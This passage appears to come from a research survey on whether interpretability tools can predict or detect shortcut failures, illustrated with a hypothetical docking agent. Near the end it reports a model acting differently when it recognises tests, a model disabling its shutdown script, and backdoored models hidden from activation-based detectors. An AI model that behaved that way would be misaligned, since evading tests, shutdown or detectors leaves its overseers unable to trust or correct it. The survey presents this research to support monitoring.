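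The predictors could read activations but not change them. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues ruled out steering and patching because using either comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor has to guess. The restriction made the test fair, but investigators working on a real model have no reason to accept it.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing show how a search can take causes into account. They studied one model that gave harmful answers after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information, and another that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. For each, they collected pairs of good and bad responses to the same prompts and used *attribution* to estimate how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributed to the bad ones. A feature's attribution is roughly its activation minus its average activation, multiplied by how strongly the output responds to a small change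 in the feature. They then steered with the 100 highest-ranked features to check the estimates.

More of these features changed the behaviour than of the 100 features whose activity differed most between the misbehaving model and a well-behaved one. The same feature ranked first in both studies. It was associated with provocative, over-the-top language, which would not have been an obvious candidate for either problem. Adding it to well-behaved models increased harmful answers by 53% and unwarranted endorsement by 40%.

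Dupre la Tour and Mossing needed examples of bad behaviour to compare with good, but attribution itself does not require them. An investigator could apply it to the docking agent's steering on an ordinary night. Suppose the mixed agent (70% flicker, 30% brightness) has the beacon 20 degrees to its right. If the autoencoder has separate features for the two positions, and both average zero, the flicker feature's attribution is 14 degrees and the brightness feature's is 6. Brightness therefore appears on the list of attributions even though nobody suspected it, and the investigator can test it with a floodlight.

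If the autoencoder has merged the two positions into one feature, that feature gets the full 20 degrees, as it would in an agent that followed only the flicker or in one that followed only the brightness. An investigator who trusted the label "beacon to the right" would conclude that all three agents were tracking the beacon.

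## Can internals seen under familiar conditions predict behaviour under unfamiliar ones?

An investigator who studies the docking agent on ordinary nights wants to know what it will do when a trawler arrives. The most direct test of whether this can work is to take many networks that all succeed under familiar conditions, examine their internals only under those conditions, predict how each will behave under new ones, and check the predictions. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* with 270 small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Their predictions were much better than chance, but the network components they based them on did not always cause the predicted behaviour.

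### Counting or nesting

Each network reads a string of up to 40 brackets and answers "true" or "false". Let o(j) be the number of opening brackets in the first j positions and c(j) the number of closing brackets. Two rules fit the training data:

- **Counting.** A string of length n is true if o(n) = c(n), meaning that it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- **Nesting.** A string is true if o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j, meaning that no bracket closes before it has opened.

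Half the training strings satisfy both rules, like `(())`, and half satisfy neither, like `()))`, so a network can classify every training string correctly with either rule. The string `())(` satisfies only one of them.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the counting rule gives "true". By position 3 it has more closing brackets than opening ones, so the nesting rule gives "false". The training data contained no conflict cases like this one. If the designers wanted the nesting rule, the counting rule would be a shortcut that had never failed.

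Li and colleagues varied the number of layers (one to three) and attention heads, the random seed, and the weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small. Every network was at least 99% accurate on new strings of the familiar kind. On 1,000 conflict strings, 66 networks answered "true" every time, as the counting rule requires, while 28 answered "false" at least 90% of the time, as the nesting rule requires. Many of the networks with two or three layers were less consistent.

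### What the attention patterns predicted

An attention head spreads a fixed amount of attention over the positions it reads. Li and colleagues looked at where each head directed its attention at the end of the string, where the network had to answer. They called a position a violation if closing brackets outnumbered opening ones up to that point. They called a head *hierarchical* if it cleanly separated violations from other positions, by giving them either more or less attention, in at least 80% of the strings that had both.

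They could identify these heads without any conflict strings, because the violations that matter to the nesting rule vary from position to position even in familiar strings, where the two rules always give the same answer. For example, `()))` has violations at positions 3 and 4, and both rules call the string false. The docking agent's scenes don't separate the two cues in this way, because the flicker is always where the brightest light is.

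Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head went on to answer "false" to most conflict strings. The absence of a hierarchical head was less informative, since about a third of the networks that answered this way had no such head.

Li and colleagues also fitted predictors on 150 of the 270 networks and tested them on the other 120. One predictor used hierarchical heads, another used five general attention statistics, such as the largest weight, and a third used only the network's depth, width and weight decay. In a harder test, they held out every network with a particular combination of depth and weight decay. The table shows the AUROC for picking out the networks that followed the nesting rule.

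| Predictor | Random split | Unseen training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who had already seen how similar networks behaved could therefore predict best without examining the internals. The random split was also fairly easy, because it included 90 one-layer networks, none of which learned nesting or had a hierarchical head. The last column is more relevant to a new agent. The training settings were almost useless there, but the internals still helped, though 0.73 is too low to rely on when judging a single agent.

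Although the general statistics have nothing to do with nesting, they predicted behaviour about as well as the hierarchical heads did. A good prediction therefore didn't require understanding what the heads did. But the statistics must first be fitted on networks whose behaviour is already known, whereas a researcher could guess what a violation-tracking head implies before testing any network on a conflict string.

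### When the predictive part works against the behaviour

Most of the hierarchical heads were one of two types. A *violation-detecting* head always attends more to violations. A *sign-matching* head does so only if the last position is a violation, and otherwise attends more to the other positions. Of the networks with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type, and 8% had both.

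To test what the heads did, Li and colleagues forced every head in a network to spread its attention evenly. Networks with violation-detecting heads then followed the nesting rule less on conflict strings, as expected if those heads helped carry it out, but networks with sign-matching heads followed it more. Sign-matching heads interfered with nesting even though they were common in nesting networks. An investigator who relied on ablation alone might have taken these heads as evidence of counting.

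The result was the same when Li and colleagues ablated one head at a time or replaced each head's attention with its average pattern. But the result depends on sorting the heads by their behaviour on conflict strings. When they sorted the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they had for the predictions, ablation tended to reduce nesting for both types.

The two ways of sorting differ because some heads changed their behaviour. Every conflict string ends with equal totals, so its last position is not a violation, and a sign-matching head should favour the non-violations. A quarter of the heads that had been sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured the violations instead. The sign-matching description had fit these heads on all the familiar data but did not hold on the new data.

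Ablating attention by spreading it evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often substantially changed the answers to conflict strings. Across networks, the two effects had a correlation of just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup components compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. If so, a part of the docking agent that can be ablated without effect on an ordinary night may still matter when a trawler arrives.

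Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, 18 followed a rule on conflict strings that the researchers had not planned for. They answered "true" if the first bracket was an opening one and "false" if it was a closing one. On familiar strings this rule gets only half of the false cases right, so networks that were at least 99% accurate cannot have been relying on it there, and it had no visible effect until the conditions changed.

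Many one-layer networks seemed to use this heuristic on conflict strings for a time during training. Li and colleagues think the circuit behind it is left over from early training, and that the network learns to suppress it only on familiar strings. None of the one-layer networks trained with weight decay ended up using it. The search for hierarchical heads would have correctly predicted that these 18 networks would not follow the nesting rule, but it would not have predicted that they would follow the first bracket instead of counting.

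### Forming questions

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on 79 six-layer language models that turn English statements into questions. The models differed essentially only in their random seeds. In every training sentence, the first auxiliary verb (such as "does" or "do") belonged to the main clause. "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" whether the model moves the first auxiliary or the main clause's auxiliary.

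The two rules turn the statement "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into different questions. Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

The researchers looked for heads in the first three layers that put more than 20% of their attention on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. They found one in 59 of the 79 models, and 76% of those 59 went on to favour the main-clause rule. The reported figures imply that about 67% of all the models favoured that rule, as did about 40% of those without such a head, so the head was informative but far from decisive. Ablating these heads changed the results on conflict sentences by less than one percentage point on average.

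The name "Main Auxiliary-Detecting head", which Li and colleagues use, is also a problem. In familiar sentences the main clause's auxiliary is always the first one, so the same attention pattern could equally belong to a "first-auxiliary head". Someone studying a single model could have chosen the second name and predicted the opposite behaviour on conflict sentences. It took results from many models on those sentences to show which rule the pattern tends to accompany.

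### Predicting errors in one model

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted which of one language model's answers would be wrong after a change in conditions, rather than which rule each of many networks would follow. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with five tasks and two changes to each.

In one task, the model must decide whether an item's price falls between two limits. It can do this by comparing the price with each limit and combining the results. The researchers use distributed alignment search on familiar questions to find where the model stores an intermediate result. They then give the model a new question, such as one with prices in lira instead of dollars, and copy the stored result into its runs on several familiar questions. If the answers to those questions change as they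 should under this method, the researchers infer that the model is probably still using it and that its answer to the new question is probably correct. They call this test *counterfactual simulation*.

The table compares this with three other ways of predicting whether an answer is correct: the model's own confidence, a probe on the last word of the prompt, and a probe on the activations that store the intermediate results. Each cell shows the AUROC on familiar questions, then on changed ones. In the other task, a model works out who should receive something, with the names changed to another language.

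| Method | Prices, new currency | Names, new language |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.793 → 0.631 | 0.935 → 0.767 |
| Probe on last word | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.822 → 0.607 |
| Probe on causal variables | 0.955 → 0.693 | 0.914 → 0.806 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 → 0.856 | 0.999 → 0.997 |

The probe on the last word did very well on familiar price questions but much worse after the change of currency. Choosing activations with a known causal role helped a little, and testing whether they still played that role helped much more. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes. Its price figures are for a version that compares the parsed answers, while a version that compares the first few words of output fell from 0.790 to 0.624. But on an instruction-following task with longer prompts, the model's confidence scored 0.931 against counterfactual simulation's 0.860.

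These findings can be reconciled with the bracket experiment, where a component's causal role could be the opposite of what its presence predicted. A component that works against a rule can still reliably mark networks that learned the rule. Such a marker helps in comparing networks, but Huang and colleagues needed to know whether one network's method was still working on a particular input. They also found that some activations in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not its final answer is right. So in both studies, a strong causal effect did not guarantee a good prediction.

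Counterfactual simulation would not expose the docking agent's shortcut. Suppose the investigator has found the stored position that the brightness-follower steers by. Copying its value from the trawler night into ordinary scenes makes the boat turn towards where the trawler was, as it did that night. The simplest version of the method checks only for this match, so it would predict that the agent's response was correct. The method can detect when a familiar mechanism breaks down, but the mechanism here was always flawed and is working as usual.

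### What a single agent lacks

Li and colleagues had hundreds of comparable networks, two known rules, and conflict cases for checking the predictions. Huang and colleagues needed only one model, plus a proposed algorithm for each task and a set of familiar examples with known correct answers. Someone about to deploy a single docking agent may have only the familiar examples.

The developers could train more copies of the agent, but they would have to run them in conflict scenes to learn which attention patterns go with following the flicker. If they had such scenes, they could simply test the original agent in them. Training copies would help only if the patterns carried over to agents that nobody could test. The closest evidence that they would is the AUROC of 0.73 on unseen training settings, which comes from networks with at most three layers.

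Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, present a method for larger image classifiers that still compares many networks but does not require a list of possible rules. It extracts the circuit that a network uses for each class of image, such as dogs, and compares these circuits across different styles of image. The network's score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class minus the average similarity for different classes. Among 48 classifiers, the score's rank correlation with accuracy on a new style was 0.88, compared with 0.58 for a standard measure based on activations.

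Banerjee and colleagues prove that a network with perfect accuracy across all styles must have circuits that are stable for each class and distinct between classes. But stable circuits don't prove robustness, because the brightness-follower could use exactly the same circuit in every harbour and still head for the trawler.

### Catching the break as it happens

Even if nobody can predict the failure, it may still be possible to notice it in time. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed a method for this called *mechanistic anomaly detection*.

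ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) applies the idea to the model from *Eliciting latent knowledge* that predicts camera footage, here of a diamond in a vault. In all the training examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. Researchers would find an explanation of how the model's calculations lead it to predict this. When the model predicts in a new situation that the diamond will appear on camera, they would check whether the same explanation applies. If a thief has left a fake, the prediction may be the same but have a different cause, in which case the system would raise an alarm.

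This differs from looking for unusual inputs, because a model can process a strange input in the usual way or an ordinary-looking input in an unusual way. ARC hoped the method would also catch a model that behaved well in training for strategic reasons and then changed its behaviour after deployment.

The theory is far from complete. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later overview by a researcher at ARC, describes this line of work as "mostly on the back burner". The researcher, giving a personal view, says nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, though many colleagues are still optimistic. ARC now concentrates on estimating how often a network will behave in some way from its weights, without relying on samples of its behaviour. It aims to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure even when no tested input has produced one. This would apply to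 a shortcut that has not yet failed, but the estimate also requires a description of the inputs the network will meet. For the docking agent, that description would have to include trawlers.

Simpler detectors already exist. One common kind records the agent's activations on trusted inputs and measures how far new activations are from them using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the activations usually vary in each direction. Suppose the docking agent stores the positions of the flickering light and the brightest light, and that on ordinary nights each varies with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, while the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 1 degree. On the trawler night the positions are 20 and −20. Neither is unusual by itself, but the difference of 40 degrees is 40 standard deviations from normal. The detector would raise an alarm even if nobody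 knew what either activation represented.

It would raise the same alarm for an agent that stored both positions and steered correctly by the flicker, so it cannot distinguish a shortcut from robust tracking. It could still warn a human to take the helm. But if the agent stores only the position of the brightest light, its internals would look the same on the trawler night as on any other night.

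In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many detectors that use a model's internals to flag anomalous behaviour. They trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt named a character like "Alice" and to use a faulty heuristic when it named one like "Bob". They first gave the detectors only easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob-like cases among harder questions with new names.

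A detector based on Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B. No detector worked for every model and task. On Llama, the average AUROC across detectors was 0.932 for addition, but for judging whether a text was positive or negative it was 0.528, which is close to chance.

The researchers also scored the detectors on questions where the faulty heuristic gave the right answer, as a shortcut does before it fails. The Mahalanobis detector did slightly better on these than on questions where the heuristic was wrong (0.828 against 0.790 on Mistral). This is encouraging, but the detector may have been responding to the kind of character rather than to the heuristic. Detection was usually easier when the only names were Alice and Bob, which suggests that the names themselves helped.

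In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) compare inputs using a network's errors rather than its activations. They make many small random changes to the network's weights and record how its error changes on trusted inputs and on a new one. If the network uses the same mechanism for two inputs, its errors on them should rise and fall together. A low correlation with all the trusted inputs suggests that the network is handling the new input differently.

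Tests of the new method used language models with planted backdoors, which make a model misbehave when the input contains a trigger. In one case the trigger was a short biography indicating the user was a software engineer. The new method had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.554 for Mahalanobis distance. The new method also had an AUROC of 1.000 on a model trained specifically to hide its backdoor from detectors that read activations.

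Ordinary shortcuts are harder to detect this way than backdoors. Keenan and colleagues explain their success partly by the fact that a hidden backdoor must use changes to the weights that barely affect normal behaviour. The brightness-follower's shortcut is its normal behaviour, so its errors on the trawler night would probably be correlated with those on ordinary nights. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that users must trust the mechanisms that produce the outputs on trusted inputs, as well as the outputs themselves, and here the mechanism is in doubt.

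### Monitors for game-playing agents and robots

In CoinRun, an agent's internals lacked the information a monitor needed. The agent in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) had learned to run right, and it asked an expert for its next move whenever a monitor detected something unusual. Monitors that measured uncertainty in the agent's choice of action mostly triggered requests at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin. A monitor that used the agent's activations triggered requests earlier, but it worked no better than requesting help at random times.

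To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two monitors directly on levels with misplaced coins. The monitor that received the game's images requested help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was in view and never when it was not. The monitor that received only the agent's activations requested help in 6.1% of steps with the coin in view and 13.4% without it, because it had learned to do so near ledges, where coins often were. The researchers conclude that the agent's activations probably do not represent the coin. This problem does not affect every agent with a shortcut, since the maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied did represent the cheese. Still, a monitor should probably have direct access to the scene.

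*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) studied OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. In simulated tasks, covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut the model's success rate from 57% to 17%. Mahato and Ren trained a linear probe to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. On failed runs with the rectangle, the probe had an AUROC of 0.972, compared with 0.496 for a measure of how much the robot's actions varied under small changes to the image.

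The probe was less useful than this suggests. Steps close to a failure were rare, and only about 35% of the steps the probe flagged were close to one, averaged across possible thresholds. When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC fell to 0.689. With a normal image, the probe gave an average of 3.32 warnings per run, though some of these may have been justified, since the robot failed in 43% of those runs.

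The training and test runs also used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. The probe may therefore have recognised a familiar run, a degraded image or the late stages of a task instead of an approaching failure. Mahato and Ren say the result shows that the steps before a failure are separable in hindsight, not that the probe can predict failures in new runs.

The probe also had to be trained on recorded failures, and an agent whose shortcut has never failed provides none. Mahato and Ren mention an earlier method, FAIL-Detect, that measures uncertainty instead. But a brightness-follower may be no less certain than usual when it sees a bright floodlight and steers towards the trawler.

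## What combination of evidence would justify calling the tracking robust?

A probe, a patch and a conflict test provide evidence for different claims about the docking agent, so an investigator must state which claim each one supports before combining them. Joshi and colleagues propose a framework for doing this, based on causal inference.

### Matching claims to evidence

The framework uses three levels of question, which come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

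- **Association.** Does A tend to go with B? For example, do the agent's activations vary with the beacon's position?
- **Intervention.** Does changing A change B? If somebody moves only the brightest light, does the steering change on average?
- **Counterfactual.** In this particular case, would changing A have changed B? On the night the boat headed for the trawler, would it have docked if the floodlight had been off?

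Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at a higher one. Suppose that on real nights, another light outshines the beacon mainly when fog dims the beacon. If the boat misses the dock on those nights, a tester can't tell from the record whether the brighter light drew it away or the fog hid the flicker. The tester can find out by switching on a floodlight on a clear night.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims very hard to verify, partly because someone has to decide what to hold fixed. Such claims are easier to check for the docking agent than for most things, because an investigator can replay the recorded camera images from the night in question and overwrite one activation. But to find out what would have happened without the floodlight, the investigator also has to decide whether to remove its reflections from the water.

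The framework also requires an exact statement of the *estimand*, the quantity a claim is about. For robust tracking, this could be the proportion of nights, across the stated range of conditions, on which the boat would dock if somebody put the brightest light in a random place. A probe's accuracy and the boat's success rate on ordinary nights are different quantities.

Finally, the investigator should state which explanations the evidence cannot separate. Joshi and colleagues call a set of such explanations an *equivalence class*. In the earlier two-weight example, the agent computes a·s + b·p from the beacon's side (s) and the brightest light's side (p). The investigator can learn at most the sum of the weights from ordinary scenes, so all pairs of weights with the same sum belong to one class.

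A conflict test with s = 1 and p = −1 narrows the class, because the boat turns right only if a is larger than b. An agent with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 passes this test, but so does one with 0.55 and 0.45. A floodlight three times as strong (p = −3) separates them, because the first agent gets 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and turns right, while the second gets 0.55 − 1.35 = −0.8 and turns left. Joshi and colleagues compare this kind of discovery to using a magnet to tell a magnetised iron filing from an ordinary one that looks and weighs the same.

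Evidence from a model's internals can also fit more than one explanation, as it did when patching could not separate two cues that had always agreed. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give the example of a translation model with a neuron that makes it write the masculine "el" in Spanish. In its training data, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor, so the neuron might detect doctors, which would be a bias, or males, which would not.

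The table applies the framework to the docking agent.

| Evidence | Level | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boat docks on 1,000 ordinary nights | Association | The agent follows something that goes with the beacon on such nights | What it follows |
| A probe reads the beacon's position in conflict scenes | Association | The activations contain the position even when brightness disagrees | Whether the steering uses it |
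| Patching the flicker's position turns the boat, and patching the brightest light's does not | Intervention | In these scenes, the steering depends on the first and not noticeably on the second | Backups, combinations of cues, and other scenes |
| The boat docks despite a staged floodlight | Intervention | Brightness does not control the steering in scenes of this kind | Every proxy that still agreed with the beacon |
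| The internals resemble those of other networks that later proved robust | Association | This agent is more likely than average to be robust | Whether it is an exception |

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This doesn't mean that half of the findings are wrong, because the team judged the strength of a claim partly from verbs such as "encodes", which many people use loosely.

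### A calculation with three hypotheses

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that the docking agent tracks the beacon robustly, a 30% chance that it follows brightness, and a 20% chance that it follows an unidentified proxy. The agent then passes a conflict test with a floodlight. A robust tracker would pass 95% of the time, allowing for occasional accidents, and so would an agent that follows something unrelated to brightness. A brightness-follower would pass 5% of the time by luck.

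To update the probabilities, the investigator multiplies each by the chance of passing, then divides by the total of the three products, 0.68.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of passing | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust tracking | 50% | 0.95 | 0.475 | 70% |
| Brightness | 30% | 0.05 | 0.015 | 2% |
| Unnamed proxy | 20% | 0.95 | 0.190 | 28% |

The test nearly rules out brightness as the explanation, but it also makes an unnamed proxy more likely. Robust tracking was two and a half times as likely as an unnamed proxy before the test, and it still is, because the result was equally likely under both hypotheses. Further tests of brightness can't change that ratio, so a second pass raises the probability of robust tracking only to 71.3%, and no number of passes can raise it above 71.4%.

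These figures are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the starting share given to the unnamed proxy. Someone who began with 35% for robust tracking and 35% for an unnamed proxy could never get above 50% for robust tracking by testing brightness. Nobody has a reliable way to set these starting figures for a real agent.

The investigator next needs a test that an agent following an unnamed proxy would often fail. Designing one doesn't require knowing what the proxy is. The earlier test of moving only the flicker to another lamp is an example, because it also separates the signal from any unlisted cue that stays behind. But some cues might move with the flicker, such as a slight tint that the flicker circuit gives the light. Suppose an agent that follows an unnamed proxy has a 40% chance of passing this test, and the other two chances are as before. A pass would then raise the probability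 of robust tracking from 70% to 85% and lower that of an unnamed proxy from 28% to 14%.

Whether 85% is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. It might be enough for a toy boat, but it would not be enough for a passenger ferry.

### Tests that share a blind spot

The investigator might now add evidence from a probe. A robust tracker has to carry information about the flicker's position, while an agent that follows a proxy may have discarded it. Suppose a probe would find the flicker's position in 99% of robust trackers and 50% of other agents. If the probe finds it, the probability of robust tracking rises from 85% to 92%.

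But this may count the same evidence twice. If the agent follows the tint, it passes the flicker test because the tint moved too. The probe may then succeed by reading the tint. The correct formula for two results under a hypothesis H is

P(first and second | H) = P(first | H) × P(second | first, H).

The last term is the probability of the second result given the first. Among agents that passed the flicker test by following the tint, the probe might succeed 99% of the time instead of 50%. If all the remaining proxies were of this kind, the probe's success would add nothing, and the investigator's confidence should stay at 85%.

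Treating related test results as independent causes a larger error as the number of tests grows. Suppose the investigator has ruled out brightness, and robust tracking is two and a half times as likely as an unnamed proxy. The agent then passes ten tests, each of which a robust tracker always passes and an unnamed proxy passes half the time. If the results were independent, a proxy would pass all ten about once in a thousand times, so the probability of robust tracking would rise to 99.96%. But suppose the tests all take place in the same tank, where half of the possible proxies always work and the other half never do. A proxy that passes the first test will then pass the other nine, so the probability of robust tracking rises only to 83%.

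Different methods can also miss the same problem. If an investigator uses the same ordinary recordings to train a probe, choose a direction to patch and set the normal range for an anomaly detector, all three results may depend on the same confounder. It would be more useful to repeat one method with a lamp that has a different circuit, or to ask someone who hasn't seen the first list of cues to write another.

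### Several cues and one internal state

The evidence so far supports robust tracking mostly by ruling out alternatives. The philosopher Fred Dretske's 1986 paper "Misrepresentation" suggests a more direct kind. If several separate cues lead to one internal state that drives action, the state is better understood as being about the distant object than about any one cue.

Dretske was addressing an old problem in the philosophy of mind, which is how to tell which of a mental state's causes determine what it is about. For example, a group of cells in a toad's brain responds to worms, but also to the worm-shaped images that worms cast on the toad's retina. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes the same problem for thoughts about dogs and reports no generally accepted solution.

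Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* sets out Dretske's argument that if an animal has only one way of detecting something, there is no principled reason to say that its internal state is about the object instead of the stimulus. But suppose a rat can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and either is enough to produce the same state. Then the state can't be about just the image or just the sound, and the snake is the obvious remaining candidate.

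The state also has to affect behaviour. Dretske (1984, in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*) compares a representation that does not guide behaviour to a picture of a black horse used to cover a hole in a wall. A picture of a white cow would cover the hole just as well, so what the picture shows is irrelevant to its function.

The original docking agent has only the flicker, so the argument doesn't apply to it. But suppose the dock also rings a bell and the boat has microphones. An investigator could test for convergence in three steps:

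1. **Remove each cue.** Check that the boat can dock by the flicker alone and by the bell alone.
2. **Swap the internal state.** Find a state that seems to hold the dock's position. Copy it from a run with only the bell, with the dock on the right, into a run with only the flicker, with the dock on the left. If the boat turns right, the steering uses the same state for both cues.
3. **Teach a new cue.** Train a copy of the agent to set that state from a radio pulse, without changing the part that steers. Then check whether the boat can use the pulse for manoeuvres it has practised only with the other cues, such as docking against the tide.

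The third step comes from Dretske's reply to the objection that the rat's state is about certain cues, "snake-like image or snake-like sound", and not about the snake. Dretske answered that some animals can learn new cues, such as the snake's smell, so no fixed list of cues describes what the state is about over time. Garson adds that the mechanism's function is to respond to whatever cues the animal learns, so a fixed list would be wrong even at a single moment. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that the appeal to learning does not explain how such a state could misrepresent the world.

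Dretske's reply is weaker for an AI agent whose weights no longer change, because the set of cues that can trigger its internal state is fixed. Training a copy shows what the agent could learn, but not what the original follows. The same learning process can also pick up proxies that can fail, such as a bell that always rings at the dock in training when a buoy elsewhere has the same bell.

A bundle of proxies could pass all three steps. Suppose the agent uses a lamp's brightness, height and whiteness instead of the flicker and the bell, and any one of these cues can set the state that drives the steering. The cues converge on that state, and the investigator could teach the agent a fourth. But the agent would steer the boat towards a trawler with a bright, white lamp high on its mast.

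In *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*, Aizawa (1994) discusses a related theory by the philosopher Dan Lloyd that clarifies the role of independence. Lloyd imagines a simple device called Squint, which moves forward only when two light detectors fire together. One light in the area both detectors cover will set them off, but so will two separate lights, each in an area only one detector covers. Lloyd argues that the single light is the more likely cause. If each area has a light 1% of the time, independently of the others, a particular pair of areas will both have one only 0.01% of the time.

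Suppose each of the boat's three cues points to the wrong place on 2% of nights, and the boat goes wherever at least two of them point. If the errors are independent, at least two cues will be wrong on only about 0.12% of nights. If one trawler causes all three errors, all three cues will be wrong on 2% of nights, the same rate as for a single cue. Testers should look for objects that could cause errors in several cues at once.

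Convergence also helps more with some proxies than with others. Garson separates the question of whether the toad's cells respond to the worm or to its retinal image from the question of how they represent the worm, for example as food or as a small, long, moving thing. Dretske's argument addresses only the first question. Applied to the docking agent, it could provide evidence that the agent isn't just following a pattern of pixels, such as one caused by a flaw in the camera. But the dock and a trawler's lamp are both objects in the outside world, so the argument can't show which one the agent follows, and conflict tests are still needed.

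### The dispute over standards

Researchers disagree about how much of this an interpretability result should have to provide. Nanda and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why their team at Google DeepMind gave up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. They now judge tools by *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks that stand in for a goal researchers cannot yet test directly. Success on a good proxy task would make the researchers more confident that they were approaching the goal.

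The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, by Nanda and colleagues, is an audit of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests fell to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Nanda reports that Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on prompts like "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". When they subtracted the difference from the model's activations, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. This simple method was enough to show that the 0% was misleading, but not that 8% was the true rate. Nanda and colleagues say the fix was only partial.

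They also expected probes built from a few sparse autoencoder features to work better under new conditions, but this was mostly false. They concluded that the method didn't justify so much of the field's effort, although it was still good for discovering unexpected things inside a model. They doubt they could have concluded this confidently by continuing to measure how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations.

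Joshi and colleagues instead think researchers should have expected failures of this kind, because the training data did not determine which features should carry over to new conditions. They argue that success on a proxy task supports a broader claim only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the task but fail at the real goal. This is the same problem as in the docking example, but it concerns the tool rather than the agent.

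Nanda and colleagues illustrate this danger with a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". Such a detector could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways in which doing well on a task could fail to advance its goal. Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, supports their approach but objects that they don't explain how anyone would notice when this had happened.

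The two positions overlap. Nanda and colleagues accept a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task for understanding, and Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. For the docking agent, a suitable task would be to repeat Li and colleagues' bracket experiment with many docking agents and a trawler. The results would replace the guessed probabilities in calculations like the one above with measured ones. If a tool approved 90% of the robust agents and 30% of the others, its approval would raise the probability of robust tracking from 70% to about 88%.

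That figure would apply to a new agent only if the tool's error rates carried over to it. Joshi and colleagues' questions matter most here, because an agent trained differently might have a kind of shortcut that none of the test agents had. A claim of robustness should meet their standard, but a tool that has found a real fault should not be rejected for failing to meet it.

In Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025), Greenblatt argues that evidence from internals alone is unlikely to persuade enough people to take costly action against a misaligned AI, even if theory and experiments strongly support the method. One of his examples is a deception probe that becomes more active when a model gets a fake opportunity to escape. He thinks the evidence would have to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

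Greenblatt still sees uses for such evidence. It could help investigators find an input that makes the AI do something clearly bad, though searching too hard might make any model look misaligned. Developers who trusted the evidence could take precautions themselves, and a company could commit in advance to act on a particular finding. Internals could also help explain behaviour people had already seen, especially if investigators' readings of them predicted what the AI did.

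Behavioural evidence can also clear a model of suspicion. Nanda and colleagues investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated that shutdown did, it always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

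Greenblatt's argument is about evidence that an AI is misaligned, but the difficulty it raises is greater for evidence that an agent is robust. An investigator who finds a brightness shortcut inside the docking agent can moor a trawler nearby and let everyone watch the boat miss the dock. No single demonstration can show that tracking is robust. People who need to rely on the boat in conditions nobody can stage will have to judge the argument that connects the tests to those conditions, including any part that depends on the agent's internals.
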